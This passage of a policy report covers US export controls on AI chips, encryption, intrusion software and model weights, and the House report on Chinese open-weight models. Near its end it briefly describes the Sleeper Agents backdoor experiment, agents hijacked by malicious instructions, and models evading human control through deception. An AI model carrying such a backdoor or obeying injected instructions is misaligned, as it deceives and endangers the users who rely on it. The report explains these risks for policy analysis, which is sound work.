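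Because both conditions had to hold, a manufacturer could avoid the rule by changing only one of them. Nvidia made the A800 for China, with the A100's calculating speed but a slower connection of 400 gigabytes per second. It later made the H800, a similar version of its faster H100. This allowed US designers to keep supplying Chinese customers with chips of slightly lower performance, according to a report republished by The Republic of Agora (2025).

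In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection speed and gave the remaining measure a name, total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length)

The formula includes a 2 because each step consists of two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Manufacturers usually advertise speed in operations, not steps, so in practice an exporter multiplies the advertised speed by the bit length. Multiplying by the bit length puts calculations of different bit lengths on one scale. For example, many chips do 8-bit calculations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the product is the same for both. If a chip has several scores, the highest one counts.

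BIS also added a second measure:

Performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

The area used to calculate density includes only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors. If TPP were the only measure, a manufacturer could divide a forbidden chip into smaller ones and sell them freely to buyers, who could cluster them. Each smaller chip would have a lower TPP but about the same density. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), BIS wanted to prevent buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips".

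| Treatment | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Licence required | 4,800 or more | any |
| Licence required | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Advance notice to BIS | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| Advance notice to BIS | 1,600 to under 4,800 | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,000 needs a licence if it measures 300 square millimetres, because its density is then 6.7. If it measures 800 square millimetres, its density is 2.5 and it needs neither a licence nor notice under these limits. Someone can still build a powerful cluster from the larger chip, but the density limit makes the cluster more expensive because the same work takes more silicon, electricity and space.

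The two lower rows form what Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) calls a "gray zone". BIS wanted to be told about these sales first and might restrict them later. Below 4,800 TPP, the limits apply only to chips designed or marketed for data centres, so marketing can determine whether a chip needs a licence, and a gaming chip with the same score as a data-centre chip could be exempt. In its comments on the rule, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told BIS that separating the two types was to some extent an intractable problem (CNAS, 2024).

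Companies complained that BIS had given them little time to prepare in 2022. BIS answered that six months' notice would also have given Chinese buyers that long to stockpile parts and manufacturing equipment. Publishing a threshold always has drawbacks, because buyers can see what to order before it takes effect and designers can plan new chips that comply with it.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, illustrates the second effect. Its TPP is 2,368, just below the 2,400 where the gray zone starts for a chip of its density. Yet according to *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, the H20 was about 20% faster than the banned H100 at inference (running a finished model). When a model writes text, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory for every word or so, and it often spends more time fetching than calculating. The H20 has faster memory than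 the H100, but TPP doesn't account for memory, and neither did MTOPS.

In December 2024, BIS began to control high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor in AI chips. Until then, the hardware controls had concentrated on the processing units, according to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*.

### The H200 and the limits of January 2026

Nvidia's H200 shows how the calculation works for a current rule. The data sheet advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but with a footnote: this speed assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips half of the numbers because they are zero. BIS counts only the speed without the shortcut, which is half as high, or about 1,979 trillion. The TPP is therefore:

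1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The chip's 16-bit speed is about 989.5 trillion operations per second, and multiplying that by 16 gives the same result. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 19.4. Both scores are more than three times the thresholds for requiring a licence.

Needing a licence does not tell an exporter whether BIS will grant one. Until January 2026 BIS reviewed applications to send such chips to China under a presumption of denial, meaning that it would refuse unless there was a strong reason not to. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption with case-by-case review for exports from the United States to China and Macau, provided that a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. With 15,832 and 4,800, the H200 qualifies.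 (The bandwidth of 4,800 has nothing to do with the TPP limit of 4,800.)

The rule names one other chip that qualifies, AMD's MI325X. AMD advertises a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second and an 8-bit speed of about 2,615 trillion operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 20,900. The MI325X is the more powerful of the two chips BIS names, and the TPP limit is less than 1% above its score. This looks much like the limit of August 2000, which officials had placed just above the next machine on the market. Both limits match a product's performance more closely than the requirements of any military task.

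The conditions attached to a licence mostly protect American customers. An exporter has to certify that:

- US supply is sufficient, so that sales to China will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of its US shipments
- no restriction on the end user or end use forbids the sale
- the recipient screens its own customers and prevents unauthorised remote access
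- an independent laboratory in the United States will test the chips, or a sample of them, before they leave.

The third and fourth conditions concern who will use the chips. The laboratory confirms only that a chip is as fast as the exporter says. BIS intends the half-of-US-shipments rule to keep China's computing capacity from exceeding that of the United States. That is a security purpose, but it is about the balance of computing power between the two countries, and each country's army is only one of many users of that power.

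Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence* notes that fixed limits quickly become outdated, and describes a debate over replacing them with a sliding scale based on performance. Officials would have to revise a sliding scale less often. But it would further weaken the already loose link between the limit and military use, since the limit would rise whenever Nvidia released a better chip, whether or not weapons design had changed.

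### Counting rented chips in November 2026

A company in China that could not buy an H200 could rent time on one in Malaysia or Singapore. The chip never entered China, so a limit on exports to China did not clearly apply. BIS had advised in earlier guidance that a company supplying computing capacity as a service was not exporting anything, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

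BIS put a new rule on public display on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. According to Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "a significant volume" of computing power to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in Country Group D:5. That group consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. (The rule uses "super intelligence" for AI throughout, following an executive order.)

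BIS repeats the military reasons given in 2022, that the chips could help produce better weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons. It also mentions cyber-espionage and cyber attacks, the theft of algorithms, and disinformation. BIS says it is targeting computing power on a scale that can train or run advanced models.

"Significant" means more than 12 million aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. For H200s, the conversion is:

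12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

A customer can therefore rent up to 757 H200s without passing the limit. TechCrunch calculated a similar figure of about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The two chips have the same computing speed but differ in memory.

The earlier AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced, provides a second check on the TPP of a single chip. It allowed small shipments without a licence. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) gives the cap as 26.9 million TPP a year per recipient, and rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* gives it as 1,700 H100-class chips. Dividing the TPP cap by the number of chips gives about 15,824 TPP per chip, within 0.1% of the data sheet figure.

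The military significance of 758 chips is harder to judge. The 2023 US order on AI used 10<sup>26</sup> training operations as the threshold for a model that might threaten national security. A cluster at 12 million TPP performs 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it would need a little over four years of uninterrupted work at full theoretical speed to reach that threshold. The limit is therefore well below what a developer needs to train one of the largest models in a few months. It is not especially low for running a finished model or training a smaller one, and BIS gave both training and running models as reasons for the rule.

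TPP is also a rate, so the limit does not depend on how long the chips are used. A customer that rents 700 chips for two years gets more computing done than one that rents 1,000 for one year, but only the second exceeds the limit.

This time BIS accounted for clustering by applying the 12 million limit to "linked data centers" as well as single ones. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that these are separate sites that a network joins into one pool, so an operator cannot get under the limit by spreading a customer's chips over three connected buildings. Sites without such links apparently count separately. This matters little for training a large model, because its chips must exchange data constantly, but it matters more for running many copies of a finished model. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that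 operators consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese and other restricted customers from the rest, and that companies comment on how the limit and the pooling work.

The rule also applies after a chip is sold. A data centre's owner or operator needs a licence if the centre starts serving a Chinese company above the limit, even years after the chips arrived (National Law Review, 2026). Centres that were already providing such a service had 90 days to get a licence. Exporters must keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, and they may not simply go ahead if the centre declines to answer. BIS decides on licence applications case by case.

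Under one exemption, a Chinese company may rent any number of chips for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks products in an online shop or posts on a social network, if the chips do nothing else and someone files a report with BIS. BIS justifies the exemption by saying that such systems "do not pose the same national security threat". This judgement is about how the chips are used, which TPP does not measure. The exemption also depends on the operator's honesty and knowledge, because the same chips could run a different program the next day.

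BIS added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if they report their shipments. The rule also rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on the trained parameters of AI models.

BIS cannot easily check the TPP of some chips. A factory that makes a chip for an outside designer may not know how the finished product will perform, so BIS presumes that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips until someone shows otherwise. The November rule also removed two ways of rebutting this presumption for designers in China and certain other countries. In this part of the rules, whether a chip is restricted depends largely on the designer's nationality and standing with BIS, whereas elsewhere it depends more on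 TPP.

The legal basis of the rule is contested. BIS maintains that its 2023 rule already covered many of these rentals because it restricted chips exported "for an entity" based in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that the 2023 text did not expressly include computing as a service and that the new reading retroactively makes rentals violations. WilmerHale adds that BIS had itself supported a bill giving it power over remote access, apparently assuming it needed one. BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government.

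### Computing power as a proxy for military use

TPP measures how much arithmetic a chip can do in a second. Every chip rule since 2022 has relied on the assumption that this is a reasonable stand-in for what a rival's armed forces could do with the chip. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) reject that assumption. They argue that an AI system's danger does not grow in proportion to the computing power behind it. They also argue that officials never defined the military harm they wanted to prevent, and that limiting computing power then gradually became a goal in itself.

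Gupta and Reddie's best evidence comes from Ukraine, whose forces already use AI in combat on hardware that falls below the thresholds. The AI models are small, with millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models. They run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and drones that Gupta and Reddie rate at about a fourteenth of an H200's power. That would be a total processing performance (TPP) of roughly 1,100, which is less than a quarter of the 4,800 limit and also below the 1,600 at which performance density starts to count.

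Gupta and Reddie also cite *Zhousidun*, a Chinese-made set of labelled images for training a program to find the radars and missile launchers on American and allied destroyers. This is weaker evidence, because a dataset shows that somebody in China thought the task worth preparing for, but not that the PLA has a working system or that the system would hit its targets.

A third example comes from the Chinese language models Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek-R1, which their developers trained on chips that complied with the export rules. DeepSeek used H800s, which Nvidia had designed to meet the 2022 limits. The case is evidence against how BIS set those limits more than against using computing power as a measure, because DeepSeek still needed a large cluster of fast chips, and a rule that covered the H800 would have made them harder to get.

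The argument for thresholds starts from what officials can observe and control. An AI system needs data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms can be copied in seconds, and a government can hardly tell what a foreign laboratory knows. Chips are physical objects made by a few companies, so officials can count, license and inspect them. Gupta and Reddie describe this reasoning themselves, crediting Ben Buchanan with the influential version, and they do not claim that computing power is irrelevant. Intent and military usefulness would be better measures, but an exporter cannot determine either from a chip's technical specifications.

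General computing power also matters more for some of the dangers that BIS lists than for others. A program that recognises tanks in drone footage needs very little computing power. A model that can find flaws in unfamiliar software, or help to design a weapon, is usually large and takes thousands of fast chips to train. The Ukrainian example shows that the thresholds miss an important military use of AI in drones, but the controls may still slow an adversary's work on cyber operations.

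This defence covers only the part of the military case that depends on large models, whereas BIS has justified its rules by citing advanced conventional weapons in general. It also leaves the problem of false alarms, since most of the work that companies do on chips above 4,800 TPP is civilian. BIS conceded this for one large category of work when it exempted recommender systems.

Gupta and Reddie would replace the proxy with tests. Independent evaluators would test combinations of hardware, data and algorithms on specific dangerous tasks, such as writing a working cyber attack or recognising targets in bad conditions, and the Commerce Department would set its chip limits based on the results. These tests would supply much of the analysis that GAO found missing in 2000, when officials examined 22 of 172 military uses. They would also make it harder to move a limit for commercial reasons without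 explaining how the threat had changed. Gupta and Reddie cite the H200 as an example, which the government approved for selected Chinese customers in December 2025 in return for a share of the revenue.

The tests could not make every dangerous task controllable, though. If evaluators confirmed that a Jetson Orin is enough to guide a drone to its target, BIS would have to restrict chips at the level of an ordinary robot's computer, which factories and hobbyists buy all over the world. Officials faced the same problem with mass-market processors in 2000, when the computing power that weapons designers could use had fallen below the level that a government could control. No TPP limit will work for target recognition on a drone, but one can work for training the largest models as long as training takes thousands of chips and few companies can make them.

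## How cyber tools and AI models came to be treated as dual-use

Software is much harder to control than chips because anyone with a copy can easily make another and email it abroad. Governments have tried to control software exports anyway: encryption until the late 1990s, tools for breaking into computers from 2013, and AI models in 2025.

### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the twentieth century its main users were soldiers, diplomats and spies, and the US government listed it as a munition. By the early 1990s banks and software companies needed it to protect payments and passwords, but exporting strong encryption still required a State Department licence.

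Officials feared that the National Security Agency (NSA) would no longer be able to read the messages it intercepted if foreign governments bought good encryption, and that police wiretaps would pick up only gibberish if criminals used it. Louis Freeh, the director of the FBI, told a Senate committee in 1997 that encryption without a spare key for the authorities would devastate the fight against crime and terrorism.

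The export rule, like the later chip rules, set a numerical limit. From 1992 companies could export mass-market programs fairly easily if their encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 (2<sup>16</sup>) times as many guesses as a 40-bit one. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found the 40-bit key to a test message from the export version of Netscape's web browser by running idle computers for eight days. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that had cost less than $250,000. A well-equipped thief could also break any key short enough for the NSA to break, and such keys became easier to break each year as computers got faster.

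The rule also failed to keep strong encryption inside the United States. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. In 1994 the State Department decided that a textbook containing the source code of several ciphers could be exported freely, but that a floppy disk with the same code was a munition. In 1997 PGP's supporters used this distinction to export a new version. They printed its source code in books and sent them to Europe, where volunteers scanned the pages back into a computer.

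President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list in November 1996. In his order, Executive Order 13026, he wrote that exports could harm national security even if comparable products were available abroad, which was the opposite of the reasoning officials applied to supercomputers. (The order is still in use. BIS cited it among the legal authorities for its control on AI models in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).)

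Clinton's position on foreign products did not last. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, so the controls cost American companies sales without depriving foreign buyers of encryption. Few customers wanted products with a spare key for the police. A federal appeals court also held that requiring a license to export encryption source code violated freedom of speech, but later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies export encryption with keys of any length to most non-government buyers after a technical review. It also let programmers publish source code if they notified the department.

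Strong encryption then became standard in web browsers and phones. Official figures suggest that the damage to police work was slower and smaller than Freeh had predicted. In 2012 US courts recorded four criminal wiretaps in which encryption had kept investigators from reading the messages, the first such cases in more than ten years of counting. These figures may understate the damage, because investigators may not have requested wiretaps they expected to fail, and the NSA's losses are secret. The harm from the old limit is easier to document. In 2015, 15 years after the government had dropped the limit, researchers showed that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using weak export-grade keys that programmers had never removed.

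### Intrusion software

Concern about repression, rather than war, led to the next control. In 2012 researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab found spyware from European companies aimed at activists in Bahrain, Morocco and the United Arab Emirates. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control the trade in such tools. They defined "intrusion software" as software that evades a computer's monitoring tools or defeats its protections, and that either extracts or changes data or makes a program run instructions from outside. The controls covered the systems that create, deliver and operate intrusion software, and the know-how for developing it, but not the software itself.

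Security researchers objected that this definition described a method that people who repair software also use. Suppose a researcher in Boston finds a flaw in a German company's program. To prove the flaw is real, she writes a few lines of code that make the program run an outside instruction. Her explanation of how she did it could count as technology for developing intrusion software, and emailing it to the company would be an export. She could publish it without a licence, because export rules exempt published information, but that would tell attackers about the flaw before the company had a fix.

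BIS proposed a US version of the control in May 2015 and received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. Google expected to need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands. BIS withdrew the proposal that summer to rewrite it. In Japan, which had already adopted the control, Hewlett-Packard stopped sponsoring a hacking contest that autumn because it was legally difficult to take the contestants' discoveries across borders.

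Officials had not intended to require licences for bug reports. After complaints, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed in 2017 to exempt technology that people exchange to report a flaw to those who can fix it ("vulnerability disclosure") or to respond to a cyber incident. The US Bureau of Industry and Security adopted the new text in a rule that took effect in March 2022, and added a licence exception for most other cybersecurity exports. The US rule now depends more on who will use the software and why than on what the software does. The exception does not apply if the exporter has reason to know that someone will use the tool on a computer without its owner's permission, and it is much narrower for government customers in countries of concern.

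The control let governments block spyware sales, but they did not always do so. Italy gave Hacking Team, a Milan company, a broad export licence and revoked it in 2016, after leaked documents had exposed the company's customers. Israel, which follows the Wassenaar lists but is not a member of the arrangement, licensed exports of NSO Group's Pegasus spyware. In November 2021, the United States added NSO to its Entity List, a list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence.

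### The 2023 definition of a dual-use AI model

AI models are as easy to copy as encryption programs, and like intrusion tools they can help both defenders and attackers. President Biden defined a "dual-use foundation model" in an order of 30 October 2023, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). The term covered general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Biden gave three examples of such a risk:

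- making it much easier for non-experts to design, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyber attacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in software
- evading human control through deception or obfuscation.

Evading human control fits neither the civilian–military nor the benefit–harm meaning of "dual-use" well, because the model itself could cause the harm, rather than a person using it.

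A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards, which users can sometimes get around. The definition included no test for a "serious risk", so a company could not easily tell whether its model qualified. Biden therefore required companies to report on any model whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, until the Commerce Department wrote a better technical test. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model from theft, and the results of safety tests. The threshold was only 10<sup>23</sup> operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, evidently because officials thought the same amount of computing could be more dangerous in biology.

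The order required reports rather than licences, and it lasted less than fifteen months. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, and the White House notified Congress in *House Document 119-28* (2025). The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but never finalised it, so nobody found out how well the definition would have separated dangerous models from harmless ones.

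### The January 2025 control on model weights

A week before Trump revoked the order, BIS announced a stricter control with the same threshold. The control applied to a model's weights, the learned parameters that determine how the model processes information (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, *Two Loops*, 2026). Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model without its developer's knowledge.

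Weights are much easier to smuggle than chips. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a one-gigabit connection in a little over two hours. According to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), BIS worried that Chinese companies would obtain weights through foreign subsidiaries, as they had obtained chips, and considered the risk greater because weights can be copied anywhere instantly.

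In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited the 2024 Annual Threat Assessment for the view that AI models could enable advanced military and intelligence applications, help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support cyber attacks and assist mass surveillance. It also cited a Department of Homeland Security report on chemical and biological weapons. BIS called such models "dual-use", a term that the intelligence agencies had not applied to AI in the 2024 assessment. The risks it listed fit both meanings of the term, because they include military use and attacks by individuals.

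The rule required a licence to send the weights of a closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) to any country if training had taken at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. BIS would normally have refused licences for destinations outside the United States and 18 allies. Companies based in those countries could store weights elsewhere without a licence if they met strict security conditions, but not in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. They had to keep the weights on dedicated devices and limit how fast data could leave through every connection. If a connection was fast enough to extract the whole model in six months or less (about 63 kilobytes per second for a one-terabyte model), the company had to restrict it to a narrow, well-defined set of functions.

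BIS also claimed authority over closed models that foreign companies trained abroad on chips covered by US rules. Gibson Dunn called the scope of this claim "breathtaking" and doubted that all foreign developers would know about it or submit to US licensing.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), the control did not apply to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A developer might need a licence to send weights to one data centre in Brazil but not to post them on the internet, where anyone, including the PLA, could download them. Security researchers had faced the same inconsistency with bug reports in 2015.

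BIS exempted open models because a licence cannot recall a file that thousands of people have already downloaded. For the same reason, it exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one. The control would therefore have weakened whenever a developer anywhere, including in China, published a more powerful open model. Officials had similarly raised the supercomputer limits in the 1990s as powerful machines became easier to buy.

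The threshold was also a doubtful measure of danger. BIS called the amount of computing used in training a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. A common rule of thumb for estimating that amount is:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens of training text

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, published in December 2024, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and has 37 billion active parameters (those the model uses for each token). These figures imply about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> training operations, or 3% of the threshold. V3 became the basis for DeepSeek-R1, which many Americans took as proof that China was catching up. Under this rule, a US developer would not have needed a licence to export a closed model trained with the same amount of computing.

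Three days before companies had to start complying on 15 May 2025, BIS announced that it was dropping the whole rule and had told its officials not to enforce it, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025). The control on weights therefore ended without being tested. The public argument was mostly about the rule's limits on chip sales. Chipmakers warned that countries facing such limits would turn to China, and the European Commission objected to "second-tier status" for some EU members, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*.

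The formal repeal took effect on 19 November 2026, and BIS has gone back to controlling models through the chips that run them. Under the replacement rule, an exporter of advanced chips has to consider whether a data centre's customers train models for Chinese companies or provide models to them, as Holland & Knight explain.

### One skill for repair and attack

Finding a flaw in software is the first step in both repairing and attacking it, so a ban on this skill would also stop repairs. A program that finds a mistake in how software checks passwords does the same work whether it reports to the manufacturer, who can fix the mistake, or to a thief, who can exploit it.

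Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends largely on timing. The manufacturer has the advantage if it finds a flaw first, because one fix can protect every customer who installs it. But the fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, and many organisations take weeks or months to install updates. A hospital that cannot switch off its equipment for an update may be less safe for a while after the fix is released than it was before anyone knew about the flaw.

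In 2026 AI developers dealt with this problem by choosing their customers. In May the US company Anthropic gave members of the House Committee on Homeland Security a live demonstration of its Mythos model finding flaws in software. In November Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version under two names, both for the same underlying model. Fable is available to the general public, with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is for cybersecurity and biomedical organisations that apply for access. A private company thus decides case by case who may have a dangerous capability and for what purpose, roughly as a licensing officer does.

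The US government has also started to classify models by what they can do rather than by how much computing was used to train them. Executive Order 14409 calls for classified tests of cyber ability to decide which AI systems count as "covered frontier models", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order also directs agencies to assess how advanced models could serve both defence and attack. These tests resemble what Gupta and Reddie proposed for chips, and they measure the danger more directly than a count of training operations. But outsiders cannot check the results of a classified test, while a developer can calculate its training operations itself.

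Vetted access gives defenders a head start that lasts until someone else releases a comparable model without restrictions. It also leaves out some defenders. The volunteers who maintain much of the free software that companies rely on may lack the money or credentials to get a restricted model. The House Committee on Homeland Security asked in July whether American defenders had to choose between "expensive or restricted" US models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

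### The House report on Chinese open-weight models

On 20 November 2026, the day after the US control on exporting model weights formally ended, two Republican committee chairmen in the House of Representatives proposed restrictions on the use of Chinese AI models. Andrew Garbarino chairs the Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar the Select Committee on China. Their report has 12 recommendations, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop organisations from buying them with federal cybersecurity grants.

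The report has good evidence that Americans use these models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes data from OpenRouter, a US service that passes customers' requests to different AI models. In August 2026, 60% of its American traffic, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The chairmen add that such data could greatly understate the total, because companies can also run open-weight models on their own computers. However, OpenRouter's customers shop around among models, so the percentage may be lower in the economy as a whole.

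Three companies told the committees how they use Chinese models. Airbnb uses a model from Alibaba in customer support. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Kimi K2.5, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. DoorDash has approved and deployed several families of Chinese models. The companies said they had compared performance, cost, speed and flexibility. The committees chose at least Airbnb and Anysphere because they reportedly used Chinese models, so these cases show how and why companies adopt such models but can't show how common adoption is. US models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones when a customer pays a provider to run them, but the report does not compare costs for companies that run models themselves.

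The evidence of harm to these companies or their customers is much weaker. When the inquiry began in April, Moolenaar said that Chinese models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities" (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). Seven months later the chairmen wrote that the risks were growing as the models became more capable, and that ordinary security tests might miss them. Uren calls this part of the report "a bit handwavy" and points out that any AI system may have risks that are hard to detect.

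*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) showed, however, that a developer can train a model to write safe code until it sees a particular cue and then to write code with security holes. Standard safety training may not remove this behaviour. A buyer therefore cannot rule out such a trap by ordinary testing, but the experiment is not evidence that any Chinese company has set one.

There is better evidence that some Chinese models are easier to misuse. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the US Commerce Department, found that AI agents built on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. That is a serious weakness in a program that handles customers' accounts. It could result from less safety training rather than a deliberate choice,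 but a company using the model faces the risk either way.

In their April letter to Airbnb, the committees warned that running Chinese models through external systems could expose users' data to companies subject to Chinese law, according to IANS's *US probes firms using Chinese AI, citing data exposure, censorship risks*. A company takes that risk when it sends requests to a server in China, but if it downloads the weights and runs them on its own computers, it does not have to send anything to the developer. The committees also warned that Chinese models may censor or manipulate information, which can happen wherever the model runs because developers can train this behavior into the weights.

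The report also accuses Chinese developers of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. It describes federal findings that they collected answers from American models through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. In July the White House's science adviser said that Moonshot may have run a covert platform for this purpose, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). If the accusations are true, distillation harmed American AI companies, but that doesn't show that the resulting models endanger Airbnb's guests. The abandoned control on weights would not have stopped distillation, because BIS had left customers free to send questions to a model over the internet.

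In response to the security concerns, DoorDash said that it treats all model inputs and outputs as untrusted, checks that nobody has altered the model files, accepts only secure file formats and uses several overlapping safeguards. These are sensible measures against tampering and against a model that takes unauthorised actions, but they offer less protection against subtle mistakes in code that a programmer accepts after a quick look.

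The chairmen's strongest argument is that cheap Chinese models are part of a deliberate strategy to make other countries depend on them. CNAS (2026) argues that wide adoption would give the Chinese Communist Party leverage and spread security weaknesses "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". Japan's law on critical technologies reflects a similar concern. But downloaded weights give China less leverage than most imports, because it cannot switch them off. It could still withhold future versions, and a company that had built its products on Kimi would then have to change models or fall behind.

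Uren also considers dependence the bigger risk, and he thinks the best answer is for the United States to develop competitive open-weight models. The chairmen likewise want stronger American alternatives. Such models would make it easier for companies to do without Chinese ones, but they would not address the danger, also raised by the committees in April, that hostile states, terrorists and criminals could use models stripped of their safeguards. Anyone, including the PLA, could download an American open-weight model without a licence.

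## How China's national plans are read as evidence

The House chairmen's claim that cheap Chinese models are part of a deliberate strategy is about what China's leaders intend. Much of the public evidence for such claims comes from China's national plans, which set goals and deadlines years in advance. According to The Wire China, a 2018 report by the US trade representative, Robert Lighthizer, contains 116 mentions of one of these plans, Made in China 2025.

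A national plan can show what a government wants. Analysts have also used Chinese plans to predict what industry will achieve and what the PLA will do with the results, and for those purposes the plans are much less reliable.

### Who writes a plan and who pays for it

The five-year plan is the broadest of China's national plans. The Communist Party's Central Committee issues recommendations, the National Development and Reform Commission drafts the text, and the National People's Congress approves it. Since 2006 the planners have labelled each headline target either "binding" or "expected". In the plan for 2021–2025, eight of the twenty headline targets were binding, mostly on pollution, energy and food, while the target for research spending was "expected".

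The State Council, China's cabinet, issues plans for single fields such as AI. Experts from across the bureaucracy drafted the AI plan of July 2017, according to *AI Policy and China* from DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates Chinese technology policy. Ministries then wrote their own plans to carry it out. DigiChina's *Translation* notes that the industry ministry's plan for 2018–2020 contained some measurable goals. The education ministry's plan for universities is available in English as CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education*.

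The best-known numbers associated with Made in China 2025, which the State Council issued in 2015, come from a separate document called the Green Book. An advisory body published the Green Book, which contains more than 250 targets, with technical advice from 48 academics and over 400 people from industry. The government has described it as non-binding. But outsiders generally treat it as semi-official because a vice premier endorsed it, according to *Made in China 2025* (Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian, 2025), a staff study for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress.

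The 2017 AI plan gave no details of financial commitments, according to *China announces goal of AI leadership by 2030*, an Associated Press report (Mcdonald, 2017). The State Council wrote that public money should guide investment while the market led it, and told officials to draw on existing funds. Much of the money therefore had to come from provinces, state-backed investment funds and companies. Provincial governments competed to attract AI companies with tax breaks, cheap rent and subsidies.

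Zeng (2020), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, concludes that the central government mostly adopted what the provinces were already doing. According to Zeng, 14 provinces announced 20 AI plans in 2015 and 2016, before the national plan existed. Some provinces later relabelled their old plans as a response to the national one, which made them eligible for central support.

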